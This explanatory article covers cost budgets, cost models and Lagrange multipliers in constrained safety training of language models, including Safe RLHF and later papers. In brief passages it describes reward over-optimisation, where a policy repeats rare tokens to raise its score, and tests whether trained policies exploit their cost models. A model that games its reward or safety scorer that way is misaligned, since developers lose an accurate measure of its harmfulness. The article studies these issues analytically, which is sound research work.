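# Cost budgets and multiplier behavior in language model safety training

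## What are a cost budget and a multiplier in language model safety training?

A cost budget is an upper limit on the average harmfulness of a language model's responses while developers train the model to be helpful. A second neural network, the cost model, scores each response for harmfulness. The multiplier is the weight of harmfulness relative to helpfulness in the training objective. The training program raises this weight while the average score is over budget and lowers it while the average is under.

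Cost budgets and multipliers come from constrained optimisation, a field much older than language models. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced them to chat assistant training in *Safe RLHF*, which they believed was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback.

### Reward models and cost models

These methods modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. In the third step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Researchers call the language model in the third step the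 policy, because for any prompt x it defines a probability distribution over responses y.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, but its training data contain no such numbers. They contain choices: a person looked at two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links choices to scores by assuming that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

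P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a reward of 5 means nothing on its own. This hardly matters for a reward model, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

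A cost model is the same kind of network, trained on annotators' judgments of which of two responses is more harmful. A higher score means more harm. The case for a separate model rests on examples where helpfulness and safety conflict. In one from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed reply is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Annotators who have to pick one overall winner must weigh helpfulness against safety themselves, and different annotators will weigh them differently. In the team's own labelling, agreement between annotators was modestly higher with separate labels, as expected. It was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, against 61.65% for a single overall preference.

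A reward model's score only approximates what people want. Lambert describes the usual failure, over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses peaks and then declines. For instance, a policy can learn to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. The standard protection is the KL penalty, which most RLHF implementations still include as of 2026. It penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses y to prompts x, where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce.

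### The constrained problem

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, put these pieces together in the form that most of the literature shares:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, r is the reward model's score, c is the cost model's score, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and τ is the budget. Other papers write the budget as d, or call it the threshold or the cost limit.

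The constraint limits only the average cost of responses, which is less than most people would demand of a safe system. Dai and colleagues start by requiring every response to every prompt to cost no more than zero, but they relax this because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason. If 95 responses out of 100 cost −1 and the other five cost +15, the average is −0.2, which satisfies a budget of zero even though one response in twenty is badly harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures, and they list later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

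To solve the problem, researchers fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c] − τ)

The quantity in the last bracket is the excess cost, which is positive when the policy is over budget. The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, converts points of cost into points of reward. Once λ is fixed, the term λτ does not depend on the policy, so the policy maximises r − λc, less the KL penalty. Chittepu and colleagues derive the best policy for this case, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If β = 1 and two responses have equal reward but one costs two points more, raising λ by 0.5 cuts the odds of the costlier response against the other to about 37% of their earlier value.

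What remains is to find the right λ for a given budget. Let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at that multiplier. This is the dual function, and the right multiplier is the one that minimises it. Its slope at any λ equals the budget minus the expected cost of the best policy there, which leaves two possibilities at the minimum:

- The budget does not bind. The policy that ignores harm altogether already has an expected cost at or below τ, and λ is zero.
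- The budget binds. In that case λ is positive, and the expected cost equals τ exactly.

Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness", borrowing a term from economics. Loosening the budget slightly would improve the objective by about λ times the amount loosened. A high multiplier therefore means that the limit strongly restricts the objective, which can happen when the limit is strict or when it is mild but the model is hard to make safe. The same derivation shows that the best policy's expected cost never rises as λ rises, so the right value can be found by repeatedly halving the search range. These results assume fixed and bounded scores, at least one policy strictly under budget, and a free choice among all possible distributions. A neural network in training satisfies the last assumption only roughly.

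### A worked example

Suppose developers can choose among three policies. The permissive policy answers everything and has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 6. The selective policy declines dangerous requests and has an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 1. The refusing policy declines nearly everything and has an expected reward of 2 and an expected cost of −2. The table gives reward minus λ times cost for each policy, ignoring the KL penalty.

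| Multiplier λ | Permissive | Selective | Refusing | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Permissive |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 2.8 | Permissive and selective tie |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | Selective |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 6 | Selective and refusing tie |
| 3 | −8 | 5 | 8 | Refusing |

If we start from a budget of 7 instead, all three policies comply, the permissive one has the highest reward, and the multiplier is zero. With a budget of 1, the permissive policy exceeds the budget, and the selective policy has the higher reward of the other two. Any multiplier between 0.4 and 2 leads to the selective policy.

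With a budget of 0, only the refusing policy complies by itself, for a reward of 2, but the developers can do better by mixing policies. If they use the selective policy two-thirds of the time and the refusing policy one-third of the time, the expected cost is exactly 0 and the expected reward is 6. The matching multiplier is 2, where the two policies tie. It also equals the reward gained per unit of extra budget, since loosening the budget from 0 to 1 raises the best attainable reward from 6 to 8. A multiplier slightly below 2 produces a cost of 1, and one slightly above 2 produces a cost of −2, so no fixed multiplier reliably produces the mixture in this example. The KL penalty softens such jumps by making the best policy change gradually as λ changes.

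Chittepu and colleagues observed the predicted pattern in real models. They fine-tuned two models of about three billion parameters on a set of instructions and answers and then froze them. For each prompt, they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest r − λc. The average cost exceeded the budget when the multiplier was below the value they had calculated for that budget, while a multiplier above that value satisfied the constraint but lowered the average reward more than necessary. For the Llama model, the calculated value was 0.6, and raising the multiplier to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little further gain in harmlessness.

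The trade-off above was measured with learned reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same responses, its ratings barely changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini merging helpfulness and harmlessness into one overall rating of quality. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. This explanation is plausible, but the ratings would also stay flat if the cost model were detecting differences that an outside reader does not notice.

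### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues designed their pipeline to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers first labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, counting an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

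In the reinforcement learning stage, the program alternates between adjusting the policy to raise reward and lower cost at the current multiplier, and adjusting the multiplier according to a moving average of recent costs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* says a drawback of this approach is that training three models (a reward model, a cost model and the policy) takes a lot of memory and computation.

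The implementation also treats the KL penalty differently from the textbook Lagrangian. Dai and colleagues subtract half of the penalty from the reward, add the other half to the cost, and divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. The KL penalty therefore keeps a constant weight of β/2, while the weight on reward shrinks to 1/(1 + λ). As the multiplier rises, drift from the reference model is penalized more heavily relative to reward, so the closed formula describes the trained policy only approximately.

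The team started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, and ran the pipeline three times. This produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used a new mix of prompts, new human labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also wrote attack prompts to draw harmful answers from the latest model.

Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the team's evaluation set as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human raters also compared the models head to head, and Beaver-v3 scored about 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness (Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses). These results are good evidence that the pipeline as a whole made a weakly protected 2023 model much safer on prompts of this kind.

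Dai and colleagues tightened the budget after the first round, but also changed the prompts, the cost model, the multiplier's starting value and step size, and several other training settings. Any of these changes could explain a drop in harmful responses. They report no pair of runs that differ only in the budget, so their results are not evidence about the choice of budget.

They compared their method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and GPT-4 still rated the results of the moderate weights, 1 and 2, below those of the adaptive multiplier. This comparison concerns how to set the weight once a budget exists. The result is a little puzzling, because in theory each fixed weight corresponds to some budget, and a well-chosen weight should reach the same policy as the adaptive multiplier. The adaptive multiplier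 may have done better because of how it changed during training, or because none of the seven weights was close enough to the best one.

Researchers were still using this set-up long after the Beaver models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on a small language model using the same constrained objective and one of the released Beaver cost models, and describes the budget as a "user-specified safety threshold". *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, but it still needs a threshold because the penalty applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds that threshold.

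The first difficulty is choosing the budget. A budget is a position on the cost model's scale, and no one has defined that scale's units in terms of harm. A one-point difference describes how often annotators would call one response worse than another, not how much harm either would do. The slides for the 2024 conference presentation *Safe RLHF* include the question "How to find a threshold?" and describe d as a hyper-parameter "to overshoot the constraint".

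The second difficulty is that the theory adjusts the multiplier using the true expected cost, which no training run can observe. Training instead uses an average over sampled responses, scored by cost models. In the three rounds of Dai and colleagues, these models matched human harmlessness rankings on about 74% to 76% of test pairs.

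## What does a number on a learned cost model's scale mean?

The meaning of a budget such as −3 depends on where the cost model's scale has its zero and how large one unit is. Comparisons between responses do not determine the zero, and they determine the unit only through how consistently annotators agree. Safe RLHF uses extra labels to fix the zero, but its unit still depends on the annotators and the training settings.

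### What comparisons leave open

As with a reward model, adding a constant to every score of a cost model trained only on comparisons changes none of its predictions. The constant can differ between prompts, since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Replacing c(x, y) with c(x, y) + b(x), where b(x) is any function of the prompt, doesn't change the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't change the training loss.

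At a fixed multiplier, this freedom does not affect which policy is best. That depends only on how the responses to each prompt compare with one another, so a constant they all share cancels out. The constant does matter when the training program compares the average cost with the budget, because adding b(x) moves the expected cost by the average of b(x) over prompts. A policy could therefore be well under a budget of zero on one version of the scale and far over it on another that fits the annotators' choices equally well. The average would also shift whenever the mix of prompts changed, even if no response became more or less dangerous. Dai and colleagues note that if they removed the safety labels and stopped updating the multiplier, their method would revert to a fixed weighting of reward and cost.

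Comparisons do carry some information about the unit, because doubling every score changes the predictions. For example, increasing a gap from two points to four raises the predicted agreement from 88% to 98%. But the unit measures how consistently annotators agree about which response is more harmful. If careful annotators pick the same response as more harmful 95% of the time, the gap that best fits their choices is 2.9 points. If hurried annotators compare the same two responses and pick that one only 75% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1.1 points. The gap is less than half as large, even though the responses haven't changed.

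If a dataset records only one choice for each pair, the spread of the scores also depends on when the developers stop training and on any penalty they place on large scores. The network has no percentage to match in this case. The loss for each choice is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.02 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. The loss never reaches zero, so a network that already ranks every pair correctly can still lower it by stretching the whole scale.

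### How safety labels fix the zero

The cost model of Dai and colleagues learns from comparisons and safe/unsafe labels at the same time. For each pair of responses, let c_w be the score of the more harmful response and c_l the score of the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for a response with a safe label. The loss, averaged over pairs, is:

−log σ(c_w − c_l) − log σ(s_w · c_w) − log σ(s_l · c_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

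The first term, which compares the two responses, is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The two label terms are small when unsafe responses have positive scores and safe responses have negative ones. If an unsafe response scores 2 and a safe response scores −2, the total loss is 0.27. Adding 3 to both scores doesn't change the comparison term, but the safe response now scores +1, and the total loss rises to 1.34. The scale's zero counts as anchored because the label terms penalize shifts like this.

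Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining a response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labeling a response unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, and labeling it safe amounts to judging it less harmful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with cost c receives an unsafe label with probability σ(c), so the cost is the logit of that probability.

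| Cost | Chance of an unsafe label |
|---|---|
| −6.25 | 0.2% |
| −3 | 4.7% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

The labels describe a boundary that one team's annotators drew under one set of instructions. The Safe RLHF instructions had 14 categories of harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a related dataset from the same university, used 19. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labels a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's stated purpose. A budget of zero would therefore refer to a somewhat different boundary on each project's cost model.

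The logit also reflects how likely an answer is to be labelled unsafe rather than how severe the harm is. Ji and colleagues sorted unsafe answers into three levels, from minor harm that people recover from unaided to severe harm that affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. But the label in their cost loss is still only +1 or −1. A mild insult that every annotator recognises as unsafe can therefore have a higher logit than dangerous technical advice that half of them overlook. Harmlessness rankings add some information about severity, but the size of the gap between two answers still reflects how firmly annotators agree on their order.

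Rankings and labels can also imply different units. Suppose two answers each have a 1% chance of being labeled unsafe, which corresponds to a cost of −4.6 for both. If annotators agree 95% of the time that one is worse, the comparisons imply a gap of 2.9 points. No pair of scores can fit both the labels and the comparisons, so training produces a compromise, and the scores only approximate the logits of an unsafe label, even with unlimited data.

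Dai and colleagues had a practical reason to accept this compromise. They also trained a policy whose cost was the output of a plain safety classifier, which learns from labels without rankings. In GPT-4's comparisons against Alpaca-7B, that policy improved much less on harmlessness than the one trained with both. Their explanation is that rankings give the policy a direction to improve in, while labels make it possible to tell when to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety.

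The unit also depends on a regularisation term in the full training loss. This term is a coefficient times the average squared score, and it discourages scores far from zero. The coefficient was 0 for the first round's cost model and 0.01 for the second and third. Suppose a prompt has one safe and one unsafe response, and the network can give each of them any score. With a coefficient of 0, the loss keeps falling however far apart the two scores move. With a coefficient of 0.01, the loss is lowest when the scores are about +3.4 and −3.4. A real network can't set scores so freely, and comparisons with other responses would move them, so these figures aren't estimates of the actual spread. Still, the change in coefficient may have made a point of cost in the first round a different size from a point in later rounds.

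### From one score to an average

A score of −3 means a 4.7% chance of an unsafe label, but an average score of −3 doesn't mean that 4.7% of responses are harmful. Suppose 80% of a policy's responses score −6.25 and the other 20% score +10. The average is 0.8 × (−6.25) + 0.2 × 10 = −3. The expected share of unsafe labels is about 20%, more than four times the share for a policy whose responses all score −3.

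The two policies differ because the average weights every point of cost equally, whereas the probability of an unsafe label hardly changes at the ends of the scale. Moving a response from −6 to −10 lowers its chance of an unsafe label by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the average, that drop offsets moving another response from −2 to +2, which raises its chance of an unsafe label from 12% to 88%. A policy can therefore offset clearly harmful answers by lowering the cost scores of answers that are already harmless.

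The lower scores can go, the more offsetting is possible. If no response can score below −6.25, a policy can have up to 52% of its responses just above zero and still average −3, provided the rest score the minimum. If the minimum is −3.4, at most 12% can be above zero. The same budget is therefore much stricter on a compressed scale. Dai and colleagues introduced the budget to control the probability of harmful responses, but on a logit scale it does so only loosely. Averaging the probabilities themselves, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does with a cost model whose output lies between 0 and 1, would remove this particular problem.

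### What happens when the unit changes

Multiplying every cost by a positive number k changes neither the order of the responses nor which side of zero each one lies on. However, requiring the new average to be at most τ is the same as requiring the old average to be at most τ/k, so rescaling changes the effect of any budget other than zero. If the budget is −3 and all costs double, the limit loosens to −1.5 on the old scale. If all costs halve, it tightens to −6, which may be lower than any useful policy can reach. With a positive budget, doubling the costs makes the limit stricter instead.

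If all costs are multiplied by k, the optimal multiplier is divided by k, as long as the developers also multiply the budget by k. This is because the policy depends on r − λc, so a multiplier of λ/k with the larger costs produces the same policy as before. If the developers leave a non-zero budget unchanged, the constraint is different, and the multiplier may change for that reason as well.

In the earlier worked example, the selective policy had a reward of 8 and a cost of 1, and the refusing policy had a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. Doubling the costs makes them 2 and −4. The third policy, the permissive one, does not affect the results at the budgets below.

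| | Original costs | Doubled costs |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture at a budget of 0 | 2/3 selective, 1/3 refusing | 2/3 selective, 1/3 refusing |
| Best mixture at a budget of −1 | 1/3 selective, 2/3 refusing | 1/2 selective, 1/2 refusing |
| Reward at a budget of −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Optimal multiplier at either budget | 2 | 1 |

If the developers double the cost scale but keep the budget at −1, the budget becomes looser, because −1 on the doubled scale is only −0.5 on the original one. They would see a more helpful model and might mistakenly credit an improvement in their training method.

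In Safe RLHF, changing the unit of cost would also change the strength of the KL penalty, because Dai and colleagues attach half of the penalty to the cost. Relative to the reward, the penalty's total weight is (1 + λ) · β/2, where λ is the multiplier. This is 1.5β when the multiplier is 2, and β after costs double and the multiplier falls to 1. The policy is then freer to move away from the reference model, although β and the balance between reward and cost are unchanged. The unit of cost also affects how fast the multiplier adjusts.

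The unit of reward is just as arbitrary, and doubling every reward doubles the optimal multiplier. Multipliers therefore can't be compared across studies unless the studies share both a reward model and a cost model. Chittepu and colleagues calculated a multiplier of 0.6 for their Llama model, but this doesn't show that its safety limit was weaker than one with a multiplier of 2 in another study. Dai and colleagues described fixed weights of 1 and 2 as moderate, but those weights were moderate relative to the scales of their own models.

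### How accurate and how well calibrated are cost models?

The logit reading is useful only if the scores match the labels people give. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on test data for each round's cost model and for a unified model trained on equal amounts of data from all three rounds.

| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
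| Classifying a response as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Safety classification became about ten points less accurate after the first round, but the test data also changed, so the later cost models weren't necessarily worse. From the second round on, the prompts included attacks written to defeat the latest policy, and the responses came from policies that had already received safety training. Such responses are probably harder to classify. The regularisation coefficient changed at the same point, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the data.

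Accuracy depends only on whether each score falls on the correct side of zero. Calibration is stricter. It requires that about 4.7% of responses with a cost near −3 have unsafe labels, and that predicted and observed rates also match across the rest of the scale. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but can ruin calibration.

The accuracy figures put some limit on the scores of a calibrated model. If the third-round model were calibrated, its average confidence in its own classifications would equal its accuracy of 85.88%. If all responses in the test data were equally far from zero, that distance would be 1.8 points. Many scores could be further out if enough others were close to zero, but even if all the others were exactly zero, at most about 79% could be at ±3 or beyond. A cost model that puts a larger share there would be overconfident on average, so at least some of its scores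 would understate the chance of a wrong classification.

Ji and colleagues tested the scale of their own cost model more directly. They asked people to grade the safety of responses on a scale similar to a four-point rating, where grades of 3 or lower meant unsafe, and compared the grades with the cost scores. They found that the scores were "well-calibrated with human annotations" and that a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. This is encouraging evidence that zero separates safe from unsafe responses, and it shows that responses with worse grades had higher costs on average. It does not test whether the scores are calibrated as logits, because doubling every cost would preserve a steady relationship between scores and grades. To test that, researchers would have to group responses by score and count the unsafe labels in each group.

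Ji and colleagues also leave unclear which loss they used to train this model. Their formula contains only the label terms, but in the text they describe an amended comparison loss and later say that the model was "trained using a pairwise ranking loss". If the formula is correct, their result supports training a classifier more than it supports the combined loss of Safe RLHF.

Responses from a policy trained against the cost model are a harder test, because the policy may have learned to produce harmful responses that the cost model classifies as safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports an experiment in which the researchers generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF policy and with their own policy, scored all of them with both methods' cost models, and had human experts review the results. The table covers the responses each cost model classified as safe.

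| Policy | Cost model | Classified as safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 (6.2%) |

If policies were exploiting the cost models they trained against, each cost model should miss more harm in its own policy's responses than in the other policy's. The Safe RLHF cost model did miss more in its own policy's responses (8.5% against 5.7%), but the first figure is based on eight responses. The other cost model missed less in its own policy's responses. Both cost models had higher error rates on the Safe RLHF policy, possibly because that policy produced more harmful responses. The experiment gives no clear sign of exploitation, although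 a breakdown by score would be a better test.

The Safe RLHF cost model rejected 906 of the 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy, but experts judged at least 628 of those 906 safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes this to the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words. In one of its examples, a reply tells a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and recommends calling a locksmith. The cost model gave this reply a score of 0.80, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

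*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also reports that, on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF dataset, the Safe RLHF cost model recognised all 534 unsafe responses but only 44 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, far below the 84% to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured. The two teams may have used different versions of the cost model or different test data. The paper prints the model's scores as values between 0 and 1, although the original scale extends in both directions from zero, which suggests that the researchers converted them. A faulty conversion or a misplaced cutoff could also explain the result.

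The rejection of 906 responses from a Safe RLHF policy is suspicious for the same reason. Training had pushed that policy towards an average cost below its budget, so most of its responses to similar prompts should have had negative costs. The new prompts may have been much harder, or the cutoff may not have matched the original zero. The expert verdicts also came from the team that wrote the labelling rules for the competing cost model. The reported error rates are therefore weak evidence about the original Safe RLHF scale.

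A separate experiment in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoids the question of the cutoff by evaluating the trained policies. With an adaptive multiplier in both runs, replacing the Safe RLHF cost model with the new one raised the share of responses that people judged safe from 64.0% to 75.3%. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of attack prompts, the share rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, showed a similar gain. The new cost model probably gave better guidance on these prompts. But it also had a different unit, with an entire range of one point, so the swap changed the meaning of the budget and the multiplier as well as the accuracy of the scores.

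### Can ranking push a safe response above zero?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also argues that the Safe RLHF loss has a structural flaw. When annotators rank two safe responses, the comparison term pushes up the score of the more harmful one. A prompt with K responses has K labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the paper argues that comparisons increasingly outweigh labels as K grows. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, which gives three to 15 comparisons.

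The paper illustrates this with a prompt that has five responses. It fixes the score of a very safe response at −0.9 and asks where training would place another response that is also safe but slightly more harmful. Call the second score C. The example counts ten comparisons that push C up and five labels that push it down. The two forces balance when:

10 · σ(−0.9 − C) = 5 · σ(C)

The solution is C ≈ 0.12, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rounds to 0.1. A response labeled safe therefore scores slightly above zero.

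The counting is odd, because five responses produce only one comparison between any particular two. A more natural version puts four responses at −0.9 and solves for C, the value of the fifth and most harmful one. That response has four comparisons and one label, so the balance is 4 · σ(−0.9 − C) = σ(C). C rises to about 0.70, which means the paper understates its case if each label counts once.

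But Dai and colleagues' printed formula also averages the label terms over pairs. Read literally, it counts a response's label once for every comparison that includes the response. The fifth response then has four comparisons pushing its cost up and four copies of its label pushing it down. The factors of four cancel, leaving σ(−0.9 − C) = σ(C), so C = −0.45.

| How the loss counts labels | Comparisons pushing up | Labels pushing down | Resulting score |
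|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's example | 10 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Once per response | 4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Once per comparison | 4 | 4 | −0.45 |

When each response's label is counted once per comparison, adding more responses doesn't let the rankings outweigh the labels. If the highest-scoring safe response has a score above zero, each comparison with a safer response pushes that score up with a force of at most one half, because it is already the higher of the two. Each copy of the response's label pushes the score down with a force of more than one half. There are at least as many copies as upward pushes, so the score must fall. This argument assumes that the network can adjust each score separately and that annotators never rank an unsafe response as less harmful than a safe one.

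The example has another weakness however the loss counts labels, because it holds the very safe response fixed at −0.9. If both scores can move, lowering them by the same amount keeps the gap between them and reduces the label loss. Scores of −10 and −5, for example, satisfy the ranking and both safe labels. Regularisation limits how far scores can fall, but the example still fails at the strength Dai and colleagues used. Consider a loss over five safe responses in a strict order of harmfulness that counts each of the ten comparisons and five labels once, divides the total by ten, and adds the penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Minimising this loss puts the most harmful response at about −0.5.

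*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives another calculation in which the Safe RLHF loss appears to penalize a correct cost model, because the calculation puts the safe response in the position that Safe RLHF reserves for the more harmful one. The safe response has a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe response has a cost of 2.61, and the paper reports a loss of 12.2. With the two in the right order, the comparison term is 0.03 and the whole loss is 0.44.

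Real cost models can still give safe responses positive scores. Annotators sometimes contradict themselves, for example by labelling one response unsafe and then ranking a safe one as more harmful. A network may also fail to distinguish a warning about poison from instructions for using it, in which case training can't lower one score without lowering the other. The first is a labelling error, and the second is a generalisation error that a classifier trained on labels alone could also make.

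## How do published studies choose their budgets, and what do they report?

Researchers usually justify their published budgets in about one sentence, or not at all. In the three papers compared below, the budgets range from −4 to 1.495. The researchers set a budget at zero because the safety labels put the boundary there, chose a stricter budget by hand, adjusted the budget to the starting model's cost, or tried several budgets and kept the one with the best results.

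| Study and run | Cost model | Zero anchored by labels? | Budget | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | Trained for round 1 | Yes | 0 | Boundary between safe and unsafe |
| Round 2 | Trained for round 2 | Yes | −3 | None |
| Round 3 | Trained for round 3 | Yes | −3 | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues, Llama | Trained on BeaverTails | Unclear | −4 | Low starting cost |
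| Qwen | Trained on BeaverTails | Unclear | 0.8 | Higher starting cost |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, theory | An assumed true cost function | Yes | 0 | Simplicity |
| Experiment | Unified Beaver cost model | Yes | 1.495 | Good trade-off in results |

BeaverTails is a public dataset of answers with human judgments of helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues trained the unified Beaver cost model on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF.

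Three papers are too few to show how common each practice is. The two later ones build on the Safe RLHF code, so their choices aren't independent of the first paper's. Other constrained methods exist, such as CAID (2025), which also trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a language model with only 70 million parameters, under a cost limit. The main text gives no number for the limit and leaves the implementation details to an appendix. The paper's general formula subtracts the multiplier times the budget, but the objective plotted for the experiment has no such term. This is consistent with a budget of zero, which would make the term zero, but the main text doesn't confirm it.

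### Zero, because the labels put the boundary there

Dai and colleagues start from a constraint that every response must have a cost of at most zero, which makes zero the natural budget. They then replace this constraint with a limit on the average cost, and introduce the adjustable number d at the same step. Zero no longer has the same meaning as a limit on the average, but they still left d at zero in the first round.

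The first-round budget was probably a real constraint. On the evaluation prompts, the scores for responses from Alpaca-7B, the starting model, were split almost evenly above and below zero. The average also depends on how far the scores lie from zero, but such an even split makes an average far below zero unlikely.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* sets the budget to zero "for simplicity" in its theory. This doesn't restrict the optimisation problem itself, because a limit of 1.495 on the cost c is the same as a limit of zero on c − 1.495. But the paper also assumes that people label a response unsafe with probability σ(c), which fixes the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero.

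The theoretical algorithm depends on this assumption. To estimate a policy's cost, it samples responses, collects several human labels for each, and converts the share of unsafe labels into a logit. If three of ten labels for a response are unsafe, the estimated cost is log(3/7), or −0.85. The algorithm then uses the average of these estimates to update the multiplier. It could easily subtract a budget of 1.495 from that average, but its guarantee would then apply to a much looser standard, because a response that costs 1.495 has an 82% chance of an unsafe label.

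### A stricter number, chosen by hand

Dai and colleagues lowered the budget to −3 for the second and third rounds. They don't explain why they chose −3 over −1 or −5, and they report no sweep of budgets.

A likely explanation is that zero was no longer a useful limit. The second round started from Beaver-v1, whose responses had already shifted towards lower costs. If its average cost was already below zero, a budget of zero would have let the multiplier shrink, and training could then have made the model more helpful by giving up some of the safety gained in the first round. A budget of −3 would have prevented this. The conference slides also fit this explanation, since they describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint. But it remains a guess, because Dai and colleagues don't report Beaver-v1's average cost on the second round's cost model.

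The two rounds with a budget of −3 may not have had equally strict limits either, because each had its own cost model. Other settings changed as well:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on instruction data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

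The weight on instruction data controls an extra loss that trains the policy on the original instruction-following examples during reinforcement learning. Lowering the weight from 8 to 1 gave the reward and cost models more influence over the policy.

### A number set from the starting model's cost

Chittepu and colleagues chose a budget of −4 for Llama-3.2-3B because its expected cost was already low, and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because it needed a more permissive limit. They used the same budgets for their own method of choosing among sampled responses and for the Safe RLHF policies they trained as a comparison.

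This approach makes practical sense because a limit that the starting model already meets has no effect on training, and a limit that no available policy can meet leaves the problem without a solution. Chittepu and colleagues checked eight budgets for Llama, from −2 to −5, while choosing among 20 responses per prompt. Choosing by reward alone gave an average cost of −3.50, so the multiplier stayed at zero for budgets of −2 and −3, while no selection of responses could meet the budget of −5.

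They present this sweep as evidence that their choice was "principled rather than arbitrary". It shows that −4 lies in the range where a budget makes a difference. But −3.75 and −4.25 lie in the same range, so the sweep doesn't justify choosing −4 over either of them. They don't show a similar sweep for Qwen.

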